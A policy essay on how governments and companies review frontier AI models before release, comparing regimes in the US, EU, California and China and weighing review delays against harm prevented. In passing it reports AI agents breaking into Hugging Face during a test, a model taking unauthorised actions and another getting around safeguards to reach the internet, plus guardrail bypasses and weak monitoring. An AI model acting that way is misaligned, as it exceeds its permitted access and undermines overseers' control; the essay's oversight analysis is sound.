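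Experience cannot quickly correct an estimate of how often AI-assisted attacks will happen. By the rule of three, ten years without an attack would show only that the yearly rate is below about 30 percent. Confirming a rate of 0.01 percent would take 30,000 years without an attack. Aviation regulators can use very small limits because engineers test parts separately and have records from many millions of flights. AI developers have no comparable record, and attackers change their methods when a protection works.

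Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide releases directly. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Helping to set capability thresholds seems the best use of the method for now. The calculation above is too uncertain to prove that 20 points is safe, but it shows which assumptions the limit depends on, so others can challenge them.

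A regulator could make the method harder to game by setting *A*, *m* and *r* itself and using the same values for every developer. The developer would measure *g* and *d*, and the upper end of each range would have to meet the limit. If a trial found a 12-point increase with a margin of error of 10 points, the model would fail a 20-point limit because the true increase could be 22 points. The developer could then run a larger trial or strengthen its guardrails. For a model with open weights, only a larger trial or a change to the model itself would help.

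## Choosing who reviews and who can stop a release

A limit on a finished model has little effect if only the people who want to release the model apply it. Current arrangements differ in who reviews the model, what they can see and whether anyone can stop a release. The table lists these arrangements roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Time allowed | Power to block |
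|---|---|---|---|
| The company reviews itself | Data, model and documents | The company decides | The company's own managers |
| It publishes its review (California) | Documents only | Publication by the day of release | None, but fines for breaking the law |
| It admits outside evaluators (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Whatever the agreement allows | Set by agreement | None |
| It notifies a government (EU) | Documents, and the model on demand | No waiting period before release | Can order a withdrawal |
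| It gives a government early access (US) | The model | Up to 30 days | None on paper |
| It needs permission (China) | Documents and the working service | No deadline in the main regulation | Yes |

The US row is misleading because in June 2026 the government used a separate power to take two models off the market the same day it gave the order.

### The company reviews itself

A company's own staff can examine all the training data and every version of the model, which few outsiders can do. Its managers, or an internal body such as DeepSeek's ethics committee, can stop a release at any time.

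The weakness is that the people who find a problem work for people with a launch date to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security, according to a New York Times investigation described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

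In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that was meant to make self-review more reliable. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, enough authority for the staff overseeing those controls, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress reports. A board committee is less tied to the launch schedule than a product manager, but it is still part of the company. Although President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

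### The company publishes its review

California's SB 53 requires every covered developer, by the day it releases a new model, to publish the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If they make a material change to their safety framework, they must publish and justify the change within 30 days.

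No official has to read any of this before release, and the state does not get the model. After release, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than 0.2 percent of the company's annual revenue because all large developers have revenue above $500 million.

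Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect whistleblowers. This protection matters because outside readers have few other ways to learn that a published assessment left out a bad result.

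### The company admits outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can check the company's evidence as well as its conclusions. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

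OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first major review under public scrutiny appeared on 20 October. In it, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

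This result is more useful than a simple pass. If the risk is low only because the models are not yet capable enough, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion could have missed that.

The review also shows a drawback of redaction. METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can learn METR's conclusion but cannot check the evidence behind it. A regulator could let companies redact evidence while guaranteeing evaluators the right to say whether it helped or hurt the company's case.

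Neither company's evaluators can stop a release, and both arrangements are voluntary. METR's review also came out about three months after the date it assessed, so it could not have informed any release in between.

### The company notifies a government

The EU requires notice but not permission. Once a developer has told the European Commission about a model above the compute threshold, it can release the model without waiting for an answer. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The act lets it:

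- request a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance;
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it is investigating a systemic risk;
- demand access to the model for those tests, including its source code;
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

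A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's penalty.

These powers are strong, but the AI Office has no guaranteed time to use them before a model is released. That may be acceptable for a hosted model, but a recall order cannot retrieve open weights. A regulator using the EU system could fix this by requiring developers to give a set number of days' notice before publishing weights.

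### How early access in the US came to resemble permission

The US arrangement began as a plan for cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, and the White House began work on an executive order. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with such models before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

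The order, as printed in the Federal Register, also lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. Its section on model review disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop a release. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added guardrails for public use. The department cited reports that users could get past the guardrails, and forbade access by any foreign national. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restored them 19 days later, on 1 July.

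According to *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), the withdrawal came after a report from another company, not a systematic evaluation. That company had found the way around the guardrails and told officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similar in capability, faced no such order. When the government lifted the restrictions, it did not explain its decision or what had changed to make the models safe.

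OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

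During the summer, the government and developers negotiated standards that would reportedly set benchmarks, timelines and rules on who gets access (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

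Some of the contents of Trump's AI framework have leaked. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, but nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them. Open models therefore get the least attention, even though nobody can recall them after release. Chinese developers, whose best models are mostly open, also have little reason to take part.

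Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. He argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licence, but a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's models will treat the next "voluntary" request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view in June.

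TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes several security executives who welcomed the order as a way for officials to learn about new models without delaying their release. But some of them also expected participation to become an unofficial requirement.

Conner's description seems fair for closed models from American companies. The system is worse than licensing in one respect, because licence applicants can usually read the conditions.

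Its legal basis is also doubtful. The government can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. But an essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the Commerce Department's export office has said potential access to information does not count as releasing it. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. The category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which the same office rescinded in May 2025.

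According to the legal site Just Security, a formal permit system would need an act of Congress or some existing statutory power, and the June order invokes none. Courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked this authority. That protects a company only if it is willing to sue, and De Mooy suggests developers have probably concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

### The company needs permission

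China calls its procedure a filing, but it works much like a permit. It is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) and usually has four steps:

1. The company tests its training data and model against the national standard, or hires someone to do so, and writes a safety assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the internet regulator's provincial office, along with its terms of service, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
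3. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the service and passes the application to the national regulator, the CAC.
4. If the CAC is satisfied, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list. The company must display the number.

A company that builds a product on another company's filed model goes through a simpler local registration. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

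By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the procedure, 133 of them in September and October. Officials who approve more than 60 services a month cannot be giving each one the weeks of expert testing that a leading model might need. They depend heavily on the company's own assessment, and the police inspections of 2026 showed that a service could complete its filing and still have poor control of its data.

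The Chinese procedure has a clear point at which a release can be stopped, which California and the EU lack. But the measures set no deadline for an answer, so the regulator can in effect refuse a company by keeping it waiting, without issuing a decision that the company could challenge.

### Which reviews reach the training data

The Chinese filing process gives officials the most oversight of training data. The safety assessment covers the training data, and once a service is running, officials can require the company to explain the data's source, scale and type and how it was labelled. The EU's AI Office can request the documentation behind a developer's public data summary. California's training data law requires only a public summary, and SB 53 does not deal with the content of training data.

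None of the US federal measures of 2026 is known to cover training data. The June order does not mention it, and the order's only test is of cyber capabilities. The September commitment, as Duball describes it, concerns controls on models. The August framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot know whether it contains rules on data.

A model could therefore go through the full 30-day US review with a hidden backdoor or unlawfully obtained data. Thirty days is enough for the source and record checks in the Chinese standard, which need samples of a few thousand items at most. A government that already has access to a model could ask for the results of those checks with little extra delay.

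### Proposals for mandatory approval

Sexton proposes that frontier models pass an independent review before public release. One of the two possible reviewers he suggests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models companies volunteer. CAISI could easily use classified information and would have clear authority, but government agencies can be slow, and the White House could interfere.

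The other is a set of government-licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. They might work faster and be harder for politicians to control. The FRONTIER Act would use them to audit the largest developers. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

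Sexton points out a large gap in that bill, since nobody has to decide before release whether to block a model. The auditor reports only if it sees an imminent catastrophe, so a model that is merely doubtful can still be released. His own proposal puts the burden on the developer to pass review.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for binding rules in a June 2026 essay, proposing regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants the government to be able to block dangerous deployments. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own lead.

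*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people), and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He also described steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily and revealed a training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

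Speed limits and pacing would apply during a model's development, so they could cover the powerful internal models that a release review misses. Training data is not one of the five elements.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's own proposal would write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law, override the states and make CAISI the government's main evaluator. The two companies agree that a federal body should test models. The harder disagreement is over what that body may do when a model fails.

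### Arbitrary decisions

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June withdrawal "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Written criteria are the usual remedy. If a rule had let the Commerce Department withdraw a model over a way around its guardrails only when this gave users a named dangerous capability, officials would have had to test for that capability and apply the same rule to GPT-5.5.

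De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons tied to published standards. The developer could appeal to a different government authority and would learn what it had to do to get a restriction lifted.

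She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model if reviewers haven't decided. This stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But a developer could exploit the limit by sending an incomplete file and waiting, so the period should start only when the file is complete and pause whenever reviewers are waiting for an answer. With a 30-day limit, a developer that took six days to answer a question would get its decision by day 36.

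Default release is riskier for open weights, because a shortage of reviewers could put a dangerous model into circulation permanently. For those models, a safer rule would keep the hold in place when time runs out but give the developer an immediate right of appeal, with a decision due in perhaps ten days. Companies release new models every few months, so an appeal that took a year would be worthless to them.

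### Political pressure

A government that can hold up a company's main product can ask for favours in return for allowing its release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration might begin by asking for safety measures and end by restricting speech. The Center for American Progress, on the left, gives the example of a president who lets his own party, but not the other, have a new model before an election. It also says the administration's long dispute with Anthropic is a reason to be suspicious of the June withdrawal, though it accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate.

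One safeguard is to let officials block a model only for listed hazards, such as help with biological weapons, and not for its answers about the president. Every condition on a release would have to be in writing and, apart from sensitive technical details, public. A secret demand would then have no legal force, though a company might still give in to it.

It also helps to have one body write the standard and another apply it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The Center for American Progress wants restrictions to come with judicial review, mandatory disclosure and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

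Private auditors would somewhat reduce politicians' influence over the test results. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, still makes the final decision. A law could narrow that discretion by requiring the secretary to act on the auditor's written findings and by making any emergency order expire unless a court extends it.

The public would also need to be able to spot a pattern of favouritism. De Mooy recommends publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. But soon after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

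### Too few expert staff

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic testing. If it spent all of that on the roughly 18 models that Epoch AI counted above the EU's compute threshold in May 2026, it would have about $830,000 for each. The $100 million a year that Sexton recommends would allow about $5.6 million each. Using the higher compute threshold in US state laws would leave more money for each model because fewer models exceed it.

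Licensed auditors could add staff quickly, because they can pay private-sector salaries and charge developers for the work. The danger is that an auditor paid by the company it examines will want to keep the customer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the September commitment. The question is a good one, although her firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

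A regulator could choose the auditor for each model and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute. It could also repeat some of the tests itself. If CAISI picked a third of audited models at random and tested them thoroughly, an auditor that had wrongly passed three models would have about a 70 percent chance of being caught at least once:

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

This assumes that the second test finds the fault. Second tests would need far fewer government experts than testing every model, though those experts would have to be as good as the auditors.

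### Leaks of trade secrets

An unreleased model is valuable to rivals and foreign intelligence services, and each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak. The June order makes government access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protections, but leaves the details to the framework, which outsiders cannot read.

Most tests do not require giving reviewers a copy of the weights. Reviewers can work on the developer's servers through an interface that records everything they do, with the guardrails switched off when a test requires it. They can likewise inspect training data confidentially. A rule could also bar reviewers from joining a competitor for a year or two.

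Trusted partners may be a bigger leak risk than the reviewers. De Mooy puts their number at roughly 100 organisations, with no published criteria for joining. Each one gets an early look at a model that its competitors cannot use. Published criteria would let companies see who qualifies, and the same confidentiality terms could bind every partner.

More governments may also want access. Conner asks whether the US framework stops a developer from sharing a covered model with other countries' governments. If it does, an American company could be unable to give the EU's AI Office the access that European law requires. If it does not, the company may have to protect the same unreleased model in several places. Governments could reduce that burden by accepting each other's test results, but they would first have to publish enough about their methods for others to trust the results.

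## Weighing delay against the harm prevented

During a review, customers can't use the model and the developer earns nothing from it. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore has to judge whether a review prevents enough harm to justify the wait.

### A simple test

A review is worth its delay when:

p × d × (1 − s) × H > t × c

The left side is the harm that the review prevents on average, and the right side is the cost of waiting:

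- *p* is the chance that the model has a serious fault.
- *d* is the chance that the review finds the fault and the developer fixes it.
- *s* is the share of the harm that would happen anyway, because rivals release similar models without review.
- *H* is the harm the fault would cause.
- *t* is the number of weeks of delay, and *c* is the cost of each week.

In an invented example, a four-week delay at $50 million a week costs $200 million. If *H* is $50 billion, *d* is one half and *s* is zero, the review breaks even when *p* is 0.8 percent ($200 million ÷ $25 billion). If half the harm would happen anyway, the break-even point rises to 1.6 percent. A regulator using these numbers needs to know only whether *p* is above or below that point.

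A company measures each week of delay by its lost sales, but a regulator should measure it by what users lose. The regulator should leave out sales that move to a rival, because those customers still get a product.

The harm depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer of a hosted model could notice the fault and withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm had occurred, *H* would fall to $5 billion and the break-even point would rise from 0.8 to 8 percent. The same four-week delay is much easier to justify for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

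The test leaves out false alarms. If a review wrongly failed 10 percent of sound models and delayed each of those by another six weeks, the average cost would rise by about $30 million and the break-even point would rise to 0.9 percent.

### The terms nobody can estimate well

A developer can estimate the weekly cost from sales of its previous model. A regulator can partly measure *d* by planting faults, as in a data review, though real faults may be harder to spot.

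The other three terms are mostly guesswork. Few models have gone through a strict review, so there is no good record of how often serious faults occur. The worst harms have never happened. The share *s* depends on what competitors will release and whether attackers will switch to it.

Suppose experts agreed only that *p* is between 0.1 and 5 percent, *d* between 30 and 70 percent, *s* between 20 and 90 percent, and *H* between $5 billion and $500 billion. The benefit of the review could then be anywhere from $150,000 to $14 billion. The cost of $200 million is well inside that range, so the test cannot determine whether the benefit exceeds the cost.

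It can still show what people disagree about. Two officials might accept all the numbers in the first example except *s*. The one who puts *s* at 50 percent would find review worthwhile only if *p* is above 1.6 percent, while the one who puts it at 90 percent would need *p* to be above 8 percent. They could then look at whether rival models are as capable and as easy to get, which is a narrower question than whether review is worthwhile.

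### How long a review should last

A review can pass the test and still be too long, because reviewers usually find the easy faults early. In this invented example, *p* is 2 percent, *s* is one half, and the other values are as before.

| Length of review | Chance of finding and fixing the fault | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 25 percent | $125 million | $50 million | $75 million |
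| 2 weeks | 40 percent | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3 weeks | 48 percent | $240 million | $150 million | $90 million |
| 4 weeks | 50 percent | $250 million | $200 million | $50 million |

The four-week review is worth more than it costs, but a two-week review would have twice the net benefit. The third week costs $50 million and prevents only another $40 million of harm.

Reviewers could find this point by recording the day they found each fault. After ten or twenty reviews, a regulator would have some evidence for choosing a two-week review over a four-week one. The right length would differ by hazard, since a trial with novices takes longer to organise than a set of automated hacking tests.

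### Why late discovery costs more

The language model in the earlier compute example needed about 10 million chip-hours of pretraining, or 20,000 chips for three weeks. At an invented price of $3 per chip-hour, repeating the pretraining would cost $30 million. If post-training and testing took another five weeks, the eight-week delay would cost a further $400 million at $50 million a week.

A developer that finds the same bad data before training only has to delete it. The check can run while engineers prepare the training run, so it need not delay the start of training. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute. But if the check overruns, training starts late, and 20,000 idle chips cost about $10 million a week.

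The next table compares a single four-week review at the end with staged checks (a data check before training and a two-week review of the finished model). It assumes that there is a 5 percent chance of a serious fault in the data, that each check finds half of the faults that reach it, and that cleaning the data before training takes one week. The final review is shorter with staged checks because the reviewers already have the data records and earlier test results.

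| | One late review | Staged checks |
|---|---|---|
| Review time before release | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Average extra delay from repairs and repeat reviews | 0.3 weeks | 0.15 weeks |
| Average cost of delay | $215 million | About $108 million |
| Share of data faults found | 50 percent | 75 percent |

The staged version causes half the delay and misses half as many faults. It still does better if the shorter final review finds only a quarter of the remaining faults, because the two checks together would find 62.5 percent of all faults. The advantage would shrink if both checks tended to miss the same faults, as they might with a well-hidden backdoor.

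Late discovery also puts pressure on the reviewer. A reviewer who finds a fault two days before launch is in effect asking the company to give up $400 million. The company would bear only part of the harm from releasing the model, so it has a strong reason to argue that the fault is minor or that a guardrail will contain it.

Some faults appear only in the finished model, so a regulator cannot drop the final review. It can keep that review short by doing all other checks earlier.

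### The delays of 2026

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

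Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His reason was that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now loses about as much progress on those tasks as a twelve-week delay would have then.

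Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check its training schedule from before the announcement to find out. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term, and sometimes does not.

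In the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many tasks involving its Astra model could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure.

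OpenAI's pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. When staff and chips can move to other work, a week of delay costs less than the company's total weekly spending would suggest.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it added afterward uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. A company that spent $100 million running models in training and tests would need about another $20 million to monitor them. A regulator that requires such monitoring should add its cost to *t* × *c*, because the monitoring continues after the review ends.

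Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI delayed training again in September, when an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

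The companies made all these decisions about training themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability makes a delay less disruptive, because a company that knows about a four-week review a year ahead can plan its launch and computing around it.

Governments have caused delays too. The US order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days, which would cost about $136 million at the invented weekly rate. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after opening it to 180 other countries. Ireland's data protection regulator had said it lacked the information it needed. That delay came from privacy law, and it shows little about the AI Act, which has no waiting period before release.

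### What drug approval can teach

Drug companies have to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it in the US. Some researchers want a similar system for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the developer must run experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results.

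Two features of drug review carry over well to model review. The developer has the burden of proof, and testing happens in stages, so a company can abandon a bad drug before the most expensive trials.

Carpenter and Ezell think drug-style approval suits AI poorly for several reasons. A drug is a fixed product with stated uses, but when a model keeps changing, it is hard to say exactly what is being regulated. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms. A model's harms can also spread well beyond its users, and several companies may share the work of building, adapting and selling it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

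The FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours approval regulation for the most advanced models. Each of those devices has a stated medical purpose, which makes it much easier to test than a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* recommends building up to approval in steps, with most of the preparation done before the rules apply to frontier models.

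The FDA is also slow by AI industry standards. Its usual target for reviewing a new drug is ten months. If delay costs $50 million a week, a ten-month review would cost about $2.2 billion, and the break-even value of *p* in the first example would rise from 0.8 to 8.7 percent. The 30 days in the voluntary US framework would raise it only to about 0.9 percent.

Sexton, who supports mandatory review of AI models, warns that overly strict rules can delay a product for decades. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. The delay harmed people who could have used the sunscreen, but nobody counts them as the FDA's victims. Officials get blamed when they approve a dangerous product, so they tend to be too cautious. A regulator can correct for this by publishing the estimated harm from its delays alongside the faults it found.

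### The economic case for going slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that may cause a disaster. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster strikes, some industries that have switched cannot go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come.

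In a simplified case, an industry should switch when:

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O ÷ (ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − g₁)]

*N* and *O* are the industry's output with the new and old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the danger, if real, would become apparent, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The bracketed term is the lasting loss if it could not. It depends on the damage per unit of output (δ), the rate at which people discount the future (ρ), and the growth rates of the old technology (g₀) and the new one (g₁).

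Suppose the new technology produces 20 percent more than the old one, with λ at 10 percent, η at one half, δ at 1.5, ρ at 5 percent, g₀ at 1 percent and g₁ at 3 percent. The industry should switch only if μ is below 7.3 percent. If the new technology grows at 4 percent instead, the limit falls to 4.7 percent.

Counterintuitively, a more promising technology calls for more caution. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons: the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

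The result depends on harm being irreversible. If industries could always switch back, η and the right side of the formula would be zero, and they should adopt the technology as soon as it was better. Releasing open weights is close to irreversible. Releasing a hosted model is less so because it can be withdrawn, although some effects, such as stolen data, would remain.

Under the model, the case for a short wait before release is weaker. If μ starts at 20 percent, four weeks without a disaster lower it only to 19.9 percent, and five years lower it to about 13 percent. A four-week wait is useful only if reviewers spend the time testing.

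Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. One is that people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries have switched. If people learn mainly from use, they learn more from a small release than from a delay. The model also assumes that one planner decides for the whole economy, so there are no foreign rivals and *s* is effectively zero.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage. Legal liability would make companies bear more of it. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but not enough by itself, and Amodei wants it to continue alongside new regulation. Where regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. For AI, that could mean letting a hosted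 model write letters and summarise documents while keeping it out of power station control systems.

### Lost benefits and late defences

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a week, a four-week delay would mean 4,000 more deaths.

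This assumes that delaying a model by four weeks delays the treatment by four weeks. It often would not, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years and researchers can begin with an existing model. But if every new model waited four weeks and each helped to build the next, the delays could add up. Amodei weighs these benefits and still wants companies to slow down, so that risk prevention can keep pace.

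Delay also holds back defence against attacks, which is a more immediate loss. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists cyber defence among the reasons to keep building more capable models. If software flaws left open by each week of delay caused another $100 million of damage, the weekly cost in the first example would be $150 million and the break-even value of *p* would be 2.4 percent.

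The same model also helps attackers once it is public. A delay harms defenders only if attackers already have a comparable tool, or if defenders could have used the extra weeks to repair their systems first. Giving defenders early access addresses both cases.

### Small developers and open models

Much of the cost of a review does not depend on the size of the company. A review that costs $5 million in staff and testing would take 10 percent of a year's revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 million, but 0.05 percent at one with $10 billion. Delay is also harder on a small company. A start-up with enough cash for six months would spend about 15 percent of that cash during a four-week wait, while a large company can keep selling its previous model.

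Uncertainty about future rules can also discourage work. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of liability law. AI companies may respond differently, but a small developer that cannot tell whether its model will need a review may find it harder to raise money.

A regulator could pay for reviews of small companies' models that cross the danger threshold, rather than exempt those companies. Few small companies train such models, so the subsidy need not be large.

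The test justifies a longer review for open models because *H* is higher, but some of their developers earn little or nothing from the model and cannot afford one. Delay also affects the many universities and companies that adapt open models for their own use. But one review of the original model can serve all of them. If the reviewer published the results, a hospital that adapted the model would have to test only its own changes.

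### Rivals and laxer countries

Reviewing one company achieves less if its competitors carry on. A laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Fudan University describes a proposal for well-funded laboratories in several countries to pause together, with checks that each has stopped.

The same problem arises between countries, but *s* is not fixed. Suppose a review removes a dangerous hacking ability from a leading US model, and an unreviewed Chinese model reaches the same level 6 to 12 months later. Some of the harm would still happen, but defenders would have those months to repair their software. A regulator that set *s* at 100 percent would ignore the value of that time.

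On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Reynolds argued that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models and that no single country could pass such a law. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, gives a similar account for the Press Association.

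According to Constantin, officials also worry that a new regulator might end the AI Security Institute's voluntary early access to American models. Britain would then lose useful warnings, such as the institute's recent finding that two OpenAI models could break its hardest hacking test.

Some people in Britain disagree. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for pre-release testing to become the norm, and the Labour MP Liam Byrne said Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

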